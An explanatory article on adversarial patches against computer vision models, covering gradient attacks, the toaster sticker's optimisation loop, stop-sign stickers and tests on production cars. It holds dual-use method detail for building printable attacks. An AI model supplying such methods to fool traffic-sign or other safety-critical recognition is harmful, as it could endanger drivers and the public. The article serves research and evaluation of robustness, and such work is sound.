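# Adversarial patches and image attacks designed from human understanding of vision models

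## How a small part of an image can change a classifier's answer

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region added to an image or a scene to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. Some patches are patterns that a computer has calculated. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes the best known of these, a printed sticker that made a network label a banana on a table as a toaster. Other patches are ordinary pictures that a person chose after studying the network. For example, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale can change the answer to "great white shark".

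Patches are a type of adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err even though a person would still read it correctly. Research on adversarial examples in neural networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

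### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this field, has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Each number is here on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The list has 1,000 classes for networks trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments on patches.

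A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each of which slides many small filters over the output of the layer before. Every filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers called activations, and each activation measures how strongly one pattern is present at one place. The patterns are edges and colours in early layers and can be fur, wheels or eyes in late ones. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. It averages each map into a single number, and a final layer computes one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages.

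A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(c) = e^z(c) / Σ e^z(k)

where z(c) is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes k. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Raise the second logit from 3 to 6 and its probability jumps from 12% to 73%. The class with the highest probability is the top answer, and its probability is often called the model's confidence.

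The averaging step goes some way to explain why a small region can matter so much. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers the equivalent of 4 of the 49 positions in a final feature map. Suppose that some feature has an activation of 20 at those four positions and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 80/49, or about 1.6, exactly as if the feature were weakly present across the whole picture. Activations in these networks have no ceiling, and the average keeps no record of where they came from. (The real influence of a patch spreads wider than four positions, because each position in a late layer also depends on its surroundings.)

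Researchers can test directly which features raise a class's logit. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, one at a time, and selected the ten whose doubling most increased the logit of a chosen class.

### Gradients with respect to the pixels

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input of a function. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Training computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of error, with respect to the network's weights, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the same algorithm, backpropagation, to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The result is 150,528 slopes, one for each number in the image. If the slope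 of the "toaster" logit is positive for one of these numbers, increasing that number slightly makes "toaster" more likely.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class, J the loss, and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the loss. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, a classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon". In a targeted attack, the attacker instead changes the pixels to decrease the loss for a chosen wrong class. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

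Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, in which a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why such small changes have an effect. If there are n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, and each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε·m·n. For an image of 150,528 values, with ε = 0.007 and a hypothetical average weight of 0.01, the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, which is a very large change in a logit. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

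### Faint changes everywhere, or large changes in one place

Attacks like the panda's limit the total change to the image, measured by a norm, which is a measure of the size of a list of numbers. Researchers usually use the maximum norm, which means no single value may change by more than ε. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the puzzle as pairs of images separated by such a small distance that people see them as the same picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) presents reusable, almost invisible patterns, each of which causes errors on most natural images.

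A patch reverses the terms of the bargain. The attacker may alter only a small region, but inside it anything goes:

x′ = (1 − m) * x + m * p

In this equation, x is the original image, p is the patch, and m is the mask, a grid the same size as the image with a 1 wherever the patch lies and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication works value by value, so the first term keeps the original pixel and the second vanishes where m is 0, while the patch completely replaces the original where m is 1. For example, if four grey pixels have values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the mask is 0, 1, 1, 0, and the patch is white (1) and then black (0), the result is 0.2, 1, 0 and 0.4.

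The equation also shows how to optimise a patch. The gradient with respect to p is the gradient with respect to the finished image multiplied by the mask. It is therefore zero outside the patch, so optimisation changes only the pixels inside it.

Designers of defences start from the same equation. *CertMask* (2025) lets the attacker place any content at any location and assumes only that the defender knows the patch's size. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) doesn't require knowing the size and assumes only that the patch is much smaller than the image.

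The earlier linear sum gives a rough idea of how much larger the changes must be when they cover a smaller area. A 64 by 64 patch contains 12,288 values. If each could move by only 0.007, the score would shift by 0.86 instead of 10.5. To recover the full effect, the attacker has to move each value 12.25 times as far, by about 0.09, which is easy when the patch can use the whole range from 0 to 1. If the changes must stay faint, however, limiting their area makes an attack much less effective. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025), restricting changes to a quarter of the image cut the success of the fast gradient sign method from 76% to 22%, and that of a stronger, many-step attack from 100% to 36%.

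Patch sizes sound larger or smaller depending on whether one thinks of sides or areas:

- 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image is 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, or 8.2%.
- 56 by 56 is 6.25%, exactly one sixteenth.
- 32 by 32 is 2.0%, since halving the side quarters the area.

Position can matter as much as size. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used gradients to choose where to put each patch. They computed how much each late feature map of a ResNet-50 contributed to the logit of the target class, and put the patch where the contributing maps were strongest. They then attacked ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into tiles and combines them without ResNet-50's averaging step. With 32 by 32 patches in the chosen places, ViT-B/16 predicted the target class on 98.4% of the images, compared with 2.7% when the patches were placed at random.

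### Kinds of attack

A targeted attack has to make the classifier give one chosen wrong answer, called the target class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) describes both in face recognition. An impersonator has to be identified as one particular person, but someone who only wants to avoid recognition can be identified as anyone else.

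A universal patch works on any image, as the toaster sticker is meant to. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) first optimised each patch for one photograph and one position, and these patches lost their effect when shifted by a single pixel. When they instead picked a new photograph and a new position at every step, the patches also worked on images not used in the optimisation. A class-universal patch has to work on any image of one source class, the true class of the pictures under attack, but not on images of other classes. For example, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, found pictures of cats that make a classifier label photocopiers as printers.

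Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself. For example, anyone who downloads ResNet-50 with its weights can compute every gradient described above. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals, as with a commercial face-recognition service that accepts a photograph and returns a name. The attacker can then send many queries and learn from the answers, or optimise a patch on other models and hope that it transfers to the target. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call the black-box case more realistic, but white-box tests remain useful because they show a model's worst-case performance.

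### Counting successes

Studies define a successful attack differently, and the definition can change whether a patch is judged to work. A hypothetical test might use five photographs of photocopiers and a patch whose target class is "printer".

| Photograph | Top answer without patch | Top answer with patch | Confidence in "printer" with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | photocopier | printer | 0.95 |
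| 2 | photocopier | printer | 0.45 |
| 3 | photocopier | photocopier | 0.30 |
| 4 | photocopier | desk | 0.20 |
| 5 | printer | printer | 0.60 |

The most common way to score a targeted attack is to measure how often the classifier's top answer is the target. The patch succeeds in three of five photographs, so it scores 60%.

The mean confidence in the target is 0.50. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure, which also gives credit for near misses such as photograph 3. Confidence above 0.5 guarantees that the target is the top answer, because the other classes share less than half. The target can also be the top answer with confidence of 0.5 or less, as in photograph 2.

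However, the model classified photograph 5 as a "printer" even without the patch. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell therefore subtract the 20% rate without the patch from the 60% rate with it, which gives a score of 40%. This correction matters most for pairs of classes that a model already confuses, and they mainly studied such pairs.

If any wrong answer counts, the desk counts too and the score is 80%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) uses this rule but leaves out images that the model gets wrong to begin with, which here gives three out of four, or 75%. A weakness of such a generous rule is that it also counts errors that a patch can cause simply by covering the object.

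Karmon and colleagues tested patches for 14 target classes, each covering about 2% of the image, on 100 new photographs. The classifier's top answer was the target class in 74.1% of cases and any wrong answer, including the target, in 78.9%. It chose the target with at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of cases.

The rule for counting successful attacks can determine whether a model looks safe. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, tested ready-made patches on models trained to resist small-norm changes. These models almost never output the target class, so they looked nearly immune when only targeted successes were counted. But their accuracy fell about as much as that of ordinary models.

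A patch's measured success rate also depends on how its position is chosen. Kimhi and colleagues pasted a 50 by 50 patch, designed to make ResNet-50 answer "plate", into images. At random positions the patch caused errors on 39% of the images, but for 84% of the images, at least one of the thousands of positions they tried caused an error. Researchers working on defences also report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the classifier's answer is provably correct against every patch up to a stated size.

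### Two routes to a patch

An attacker can find a patch with an optimisation procedure that pastes a first attempt into training images, computes the gradient of the loss, adjusts the patch and repeats. Adjusting the pixels directly produces a pixel-level patch, often a dense, garish texture. The procedure can instead adjust the internal values of an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, to make a feature-level patch with recognisable things in it.

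An attack can also be designed from a person's understanding of the model. Someone studies which features raise a class's score, then picks an object, photograph or written word that has them. Pasting one natural image into another on this basis is called a copy/paste attack, and adding a word so that the model reports what the word says is called a typographic attack. Neither requires any computation at the moment of attack, and both test the person's understanding of the model. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used copy/paste attacks as such a test, because an optimised patch may work through the features a person can see in it or through a pattern hidden among them. If a natural object with the same visible features also fools the model, that is considerable evidence that the visible features are responsible.

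The two routes are more similar than they sound. Karmon and colleagues set pixels directly and still found fur, eyes and the rough shape of the target in many of their patches.

All of these patches are easy to see, but they can still go unnoticed because many models process images without a person checking each one, as Brown and colleagues pointed out. A passer-by who does notice a strange sticker may take it for art. Physical attacks almost have to be visible, because cameras struggle to capture faint changes spread over a whole scene, and Wei and colleagues found that they are usually designed to be visible for this reason. An attacker with a printed patch never has to touch the image file or, if the patch is universal, know in advance what else will be in view.

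## The toaster sticker: a patch optimised by gradient

Brown and colleagues designed the toaster sticker, a pixel-level patch, so that anyone could print it and put it into any scene without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or what else would be in view. Earlier attackers had fooled face-recognition software with printed glasses frames, but they had to design each pair for one wearer's face.

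### The objective

They wrote this aim as a single expression to maximise:

p̂ = argmax_p E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ], with x ~ X, l ~ L, t ~ T

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the patch, and p̂ is the best patch that the optimisation finds.
- x is a photograph drawn at random from X, a set of training images.
- l is a location in the photograph, drawn at random from L.
- t is a transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, drawn at random from T.
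- A is the operator that applies the patch. It transforms p by t and then pastes the result into x at l, using the mask equation given earlier.
- ŷ is the target class, here "toaster", and Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier gives it for the finished picture.
- E is the average over all the random draws, and argmax_p picks the patch for which this average is highest.

Averaging the logarithm of the probability, rather than the probability itself, penalises failed placements more heavily. Suppose one patch produces a toaster probability of 0.99 in half of its placements and 0.01 in the other half, while a second produces 0.5 everywhere. The mean probability is 0.5 for both, but the mean logarithms are −2.31 and −0.69, so the second patch scores much better. The slope of the log probability with respect to the toaster logit is 1 minus the probability, which is 0.99 for a placement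 that fails badly and 0.01 for one that already works, so the failures account for most of each adjustment to the patch.

### The training loop

Nobody can compute an average over every photograph, position and angle, so the optimisation estimates it from random samples. A loop for this objective runs as follows:

1. Draw a photograph, a location, a rotation and a size.
2. Rotate and resize the current patch and paste it into the photograph.
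3. Run the picture through the classifier and compute the log probability of "toaster".
4. Use backpropagation to find the slope of that number with respect to each pixel value of the patch. The calculation goes back through the classifier and then through the pasting, resizing and rotation. This works because each pixel of a rotated patch is simply a weighted sum of pixels in the original.
5. Move each value a small step in the direction that increases the log probability, and keep all values between 0 and 1 so that the patch remains a valid image.
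6. Return to step 1 with new random draws.

A step usually averages the slopes over a batch of pictures, which makes the estimate less noisy. To make one patch for several classifiers, the attacker adds up their log probabilities in step 3. Pintor and colleagues optimised each of their patches on only 20 photographs, with 5,000 passes through the set.

### Why the patch survives moving and printing

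Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the averaging over transformations in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and called it expectation over transformation. Ordinary adversarial examples tend to lose their effect when a camera captures them from a new angle or in different light, because they were optimised for only one exact grid of pixels.

Averaging over views changes which pixels the optimisation brightens. Suppose that brightening one pixel of the patch changes the toaster logit with a slope of 3 when the patch is upright and −3 when it is tilted by ten degrees. An attack optimised only for the upright view would brighten that pixel, but the average slope over both views is zero, so an attack optimised for both doesn't change it. It would instead brighten a pixel with a slope of 1 in both views, because the average is still 1. Over thousands of steps, the patch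 accumulates patterns that work from many angles and loses those that depend on exact alignment.

Athalye and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target classes. They optimised faint changes to each picture to work under random shifts, brightness changes, noise, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and scaling by 0.9 to 1.4. Under 1,000 new random transformations of each picture, the classifier's top result was the target class 96.4% of the time on average. For a physical test, they 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised for "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2. A baseball optimised for "espresso" was less effective, with the target label appearing in 59 of 100 photographs.

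Printing distorts colours, and Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in good commercial 3D printers. To handle these errors, they randomly shifted and rescaled the red, green and blue values during the optimisation, just as they randomly varied the rotation. Brown and colleagues did not adapt their patch to a printer, but it worked when they printed it on a standard colour printer. The random resizing probably helped. Shrinking a patch blends neighbouring pixels, so the optimisation cannot rely on fine detail that a printer or camera would blur.

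Making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires larger changes to the image, as Athalye and colleagues observed, and the method doesn't guarantee that the attack will work outside the range the attacker chose. Brown and colleagues, for example, advise people who print the toaster sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

### The tests

Brown and colleagues compared three ways of making a patch, using five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They optimised the single-model patch on one classifier and tested it on the same one. For the ensemble patch, they optimised on all five together and averaged the success rate over the five. For the black-box patch, they optimised on four and tested on the fifth, whose gradients they had not used. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster.

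They tested each patch at a range of sizes. At each size they pasted it at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the classifier reported the target class. The optimised patches were far more effective than the toaster picture. This control matters because a classifier that reports "toaster" when the scene contains a picture of a toaster is hardly making a mistake. The result rules out the explanation that any toaster-like image of that size would have worked equally well.

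Karmon and colleagues, comparing this work with their own, estimated that a patch must cover roughly 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time when the attacker has access to the model. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is a square about 71 pixels on each side.

Brown and colleagues also made a disguised patch, shaped like a peace sign, and added a term to the optimisation that kept its colours close to a tie-dye pattern. It kept much of its effect but had to be larger. In the same comparison from Karmon and colleagues, a disguised patch has to cover about 35% of the image to work as well as a plain one covering 10%.

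In the best-known test, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside them, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This shows that the attack can still work after the sticker is printed and photographed, but a single demonstration does not measure its success rate. The test was also white-box, since VGG16 was one of the five classifiers used to optimise the sticker.

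A harder trial used Demitasse, a phone app for image recognition that had played no part in the optimisation. The sticker had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggested that the effect might have been limited because the sticker was not adjusted for printing. But the app's model was also unknown, and either factor could have weakened the attack, so the trial cannot confirm their explanation.

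Printing and photography alone can make an attack much less effective. *STROKE* (2026) presents an attack that draws simple strokes over about 2% of an image. The attack changed the classifier's answer for 99% of digital images but only 46% when photographed, even with every picture taken straight on from 20 centimetres.

### A smaller patch under easier conditions

Within weeks, Karmon and colleagues published far smaller universal patches, squares of 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299. However, the two studies set different tasks, and most of the differences made the task easier for Karmon and colleagues.

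| | Brown and colleagues | Karmon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of image | about 10%, for about 90% success | about 2%, for 74.1% success |
| Classifiers | five, including tests on a held-out one | one, with full access |
| Varied during optimisation | position, rotation and size | position only |
| Position in the test | random | bottom right corner |
| Printed and photographed | yes | no |

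The smaller patch's task was harder in one respect, because a patch in the corner rarely covers the main object and so has to change the model's answer while the object is visible. A patch at a random location sometimes hides the object.

Karmon and colleagues also maximised a different objective, the target's logit minus the logit of the class that the model currently ranked first. Each step therefore worked to raise the target's logit and lower that of the leading class. In a second set of experiments, they allowed patch values outside the range from 0 to 1, which they compared to shining a bright torch into someone's eye. The target then came first in 89% of tests, but no image file or printer can reproduce such a patch.

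Brown and colleagues point to an attack that changes a single pixel of a 32 by 32 image, about 0.1% of it, and causes an error on most images. That attack has an easier task than a universal patch because it computes a new change for each image and accepts any wrong answer.

A patch's success also depends on its target class. When Karmon and colleagues put their patches into pictures of bananas, the average confidence in the target was 0.98 for "baseball" and 0.06 for "volcano". They tentatively suggested that small patches work better for classes recognisable from local texture than for classes that depend on the layout of a whole scene. Pictures of hatchets were hard to override with any target. The baseball patch reached 0.50 on them, and most of the others stayed near zero. A success rate for "toaster" alone is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with a different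 class.

### A worked example

A simplified calculation shows why an optimised patch can succeed where a photograph of a toaster fails. Suppose that a classifier divides an image into 49 cells, as ResNet-50 does in its last feature maps, and scores each class by averaging the evidence for it over all the cells. In a picture of a banana, every cell has banana evidence of 10 and toaster evidence of 0, so "banana" scores 10 and "toaster" scores 0.

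A patch now covers 4 cells and replaces what was there. The banana evidence in the other 45 cells adds up to 450, for a score of 450/49, or 9.18. If the patch supplies toaster evidence of e in each of its cells, "toaster" scores 4e/49. The patch changes the answer when 4e is greater than 450, or e is greater than 112.5.

An ordinary photograph of a toaster supplies about as much evidence per cell as one of a banana. At 10 per cell, the toaster scores 40/49, or 0.82, far below the banana. The optimised patch does not have to look like a toaster that could exist, so it can supply far more evidence than any real toaster would.

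For a patch that covers k cells, the condition becomes e > 10 × (49 − k)/k. A real toaster, with e at 10, would have to fill 25 of the 49 cells, just over half of the picture. A patch of 17 cells, about 35% of the picture, needs e above 18.8. The threshold falls as the patch grows, which may be why a disguised patch needs to be larger. The disguise restricts the colours, which presumably weakens the evidence in each cell, and the extra area would make up for the loss.

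*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured evidence of this kind in a real ResNet-50. The network averages its features before computing the logits, but because the final layer is a weighted sum, computing logits for each cell and then averaging them gives the same answer. Patches covering 3% of the pixels caused errors on 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet images. The cells affected by the patches tended to contain extremely large values for the wrong class, as the simple calculation predicts.

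Their measurements also show that the calculation is too simple, because a patch affects cells it doesn't cover. Each cell of ResNet-50 draws on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole image, although it depends mostly on the centre of that region. On clean images 59.9% of the individual cells favoured a wrong class, and under attack 84.4% did. The difference is about 12 of the 49 cells, but a patch covering 3% of the image has the area of only 1.5 cells. If the patch in the example influenced 12 cells instead of 4, the threshold would fall from 112.5 to 370/12, or about 31, which is still three times the ordinary level.

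Two further assumptions are unrealistic. A banana on a table does not fill every cell, so the evidence for it is concentrated too. VGG16, the classifier in the table-top scene, has no averaging step, and its next layer has separate weights for each position. The attack also worked on VGG16, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

### Is the patch more salient than a real toaster?

Brown and colleagues attributed their result to how people build image classification datasets. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so a classifier has to learn to pick out the most "salient" item. In their view, the patch exploits this by being much more salient than any real-world object. If this is right, an object detector, which labels each item in a scene separately, should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana.

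Karmon and colleagues disputed the explanation. They used gradients to repair 2,800 patched images, changing pixels anywhere in each picture to move it back towards the original class or away from the target. They reasoned that if the patch dominated the classifier's answer, the largest repairs should fall on the patch, but this rarely happened. In a picture of a sports car labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the repairs sharpened the front of the car and barely changed the patch. Across all the images, the 42 by 42 pixel window with the most repair overlapped the patch in 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the type of patch and the method of measurement. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time.

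The two claims are less opposed than they look, because a gradient does not measure how much a region contributes. In the worked example, lowering the toaster evidence by 1 in any cell lowers the toaster score by 1/49, and raising the banana evidence by 1 in any cell raises the banana score by the same amount. The slopes are the same everywhere, even though the four cells under the patch supply all of the toaster evidence. A repair that follows the slopes therefore need not concentrate on the patch, and strengthening the original object works just as well.

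The large values that Xiang and colleagues found support the idea that the patch supplies most of the evidence, and the repairs do not refute it. But the repairs show that gradients are a poor tool for locating a patch. Other explanation methods can also fail, at least if the attacker plans for them. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes universal patches optimised both to give the target class a high probability and to keep values low inside the patch on the heatmap that is supposed to show which regions led to the answer.

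The patch is "salient" in the sense that it supplies more evidence for its class than a real object of the same size would, but the word can wrongly suggest that the rest of the image no longer affects the classifier's scores. In the example, the banana's score falls only slightly, from 10 to 9.18, while the toaster's score rises above it.

### Transfer to other models

*ImageNet-Patch* was an early large-scale attempt to measure how well patches made on some models work on others. Pintor and colleagues made ten patches for ten target classes, each 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image. They optimised each patch on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, pasted all ten into 5,000 photographs and tested 127 models on the results. The table shows the three classifiers used in the optimisation and three standard ones that were not.

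| Classifier | Used in optimisation | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Top answer is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | no | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |

The patches still caused many errors on the unfamiliar classifiers, but seldom the intended one. They did move the predictions towards the target, which was among GoogLeNet's top five classes for 32.6% of the images but came first for only 9.0%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the patches came from three small, old networks, and patches made with a stronger set of source models might have transferred better.

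*IAP* (2025), which presents a patch attack designed to be hard to notice, reports that untargeted transfer between two models depends on how similar their architectures are and on their relative sizes. The strokes in *STROKE* transferred moderately well between related convolutional networks and less well between convolutional networks and transformers.

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) took a method for making patches against convolutional person detectors and adapted it to attack four vision transformers, which they had fine-tuned to decide whether a picture contained a person. The method bends the patch during optimisation to imitate creases in clothing. An attack succeeded if the model missed the person.

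| Vision transformer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 40.04% |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-1k | 66.40% |
| DINO | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues present this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they optimised a separate patch for each transformer, so only the method transferred between architectures. In their one example of a patch transferring between models, a patch made for the transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k cut the probability the other ViT-B/16 gave to "person" from 99.35% to 30.28% in one picture.

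The task was also easy to disrupt. It had only two classes, so any error was the one the attacker wanted, and the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, enough to hide a person. Cools and colleagues left a comparison with random patches of the same size to future work. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 40% or the 99.97% comes from the pattern and how much from covering part of the image.

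Kazoom and colleagues test transfer more strictly on ImageNet, where an attack succeeds only if the model outputs one chosen class out of 1,000. They report high success rates on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, without using gradients from the attacked model. Unlike the universal toaster sticker, each patch is made for one photograph. A generator network produces it from the photograph and the target class, so the attacker has to know the scene in advance.

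*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious transfer results for universal patches. It attacks CLIP encoders, which learn to match pictures with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "an image of a banana". The toaster sticker was optimised against an ensemble of five classifiers, and this method extends the ensemble to as many as 64 encoders. Using all 64 at every step would be slow, so each step uses a subset, mostly those the current patch fools least.

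They tested the patches on nine encoders not used in the optimisation, including both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured success as the share of a model's original accuracy that the attack removed, so a fall from 70% to 35% would count as 50%. On ImageNet, patches made with 16, 32 and 64 encoders had success rates of 48.1%, 54.9% and 99.9%.

Some of the jump at the end may come from a bigger patch rather than from the larger number of encoders. Huang and colleagues let the optimisation choose the patch's shape as well as its colours, and discouraged large patches with a penalty instead of a fixed limit. They reduced that penalty as they added encoders, to a third of its original strength for the set of 64, and do not give the resulting patch sizes.

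Their experiments with faint changes to the whole image, all with the same strength limit, provide cleaner evidence. The average success rate over eight datasets rose from 48.4% with one source encoder to 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. Changes computed on convolutional encoders worked poorly against transformers, but changes computed on transformers could also fool convolutional encoders.

Huang and colleagues also attacked two CLIP encoders that other researchers had trained to resist faint changes. On ImageNet, the faint changes scored 5.9% and 3.0% against them, while the patches scored 99.9% against both.

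## Stickers on traffic signs and patches shown to robots

Most of the success rates so far were measured with patches pasted into image files. In a working system, a camera sees the patch from changing distances and in changing light, and the software usually draws on many frames before it acts. Tests on traffic signs and robot arms give an idea of how much of the effect remains under these conditions.

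### Black and white stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". They designed the stickers by minimising this expression:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*) ]

Here δ is the change to the sign's colours, M is a mask that confines the change to the stickers, and x is a randomly chosen picture of the sign. T shifts and distorts the change to fit the sign's position in that picture, f is the classifier, and J is the loss for the target class y*. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. NPS, the non-printability score, adds a penalty for each colour in the stickers. The penalty is the product of that colour's distances from all the printable colours, so it is zero if the printer can reproduce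 the colour exactly.

Averaging over pictures resembles expectation over transformation, the method used to make the toaster sticker. But Eykholt and colleagues suspected that synthetic rotations and brightness changes would miss some physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs taken at various distances, angles and light levels.

They chose the sticker positions by first optimising a change that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty on the sum of its absolute values. This kind of penalty leaves most values at zero and concentrates the change where the classifier is most sensitive. They then put the stickers in those places and optimised again. The stickers resembled graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs.

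The team built both classifiers it attacked and had full access to them. LISA-CNN had only three convolutional layers, recognised 17 types of American sign and was 91% accurate. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. For the stationary tests, the team photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (up to 60 degrees). For the drive-by tests, they filmed it with a phone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the exact target class, and excluded pictures whose clean counterparts were misclassified.

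| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of the whole sign, subtly altered | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti words | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The 80% success rate means the attack worked from 12 of only 15 positions. Some successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN's confidence was 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop".

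The largest simplification was that a person cropped every picture to the sign before it went to the classifier. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the target class 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong class, LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%.

A car's camera images aren't already cropped to the sign, so the car needs an object detector to find it in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon addressed this point in a reply to Eykholt's group, using data the group had shared. The group then extended its method to the YOLO detector.

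### Four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercially available car models against published attacks. They presented the study at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, including one that could recognise both.

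Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a detector from detecting a sign at all. They chose the three that had already transferred between models in physical tests, including the detector version of the stop-sign stickers. They optimised each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, because the software in the cars was secret. Three attacks, two source detectors and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations. The team drove past each stickered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in bright sun.

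The cars recognised every clean sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also recognised the stickered sign on all three passes. The other two combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, hid the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

Errors in recreating the attacks are unlikely to explain these results. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because the code was not public, but in the original papers' set-ups their versions scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% for the originals. With only three passes, however, an attack that works half the time would fail every pass in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work.

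### A sign that stays in memory

Wang and colleagues found another possible reason for the low success rate, which is that some cars' software stores a detected sign and its location until the car has passed it. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of them still behaved as if the sign were there.

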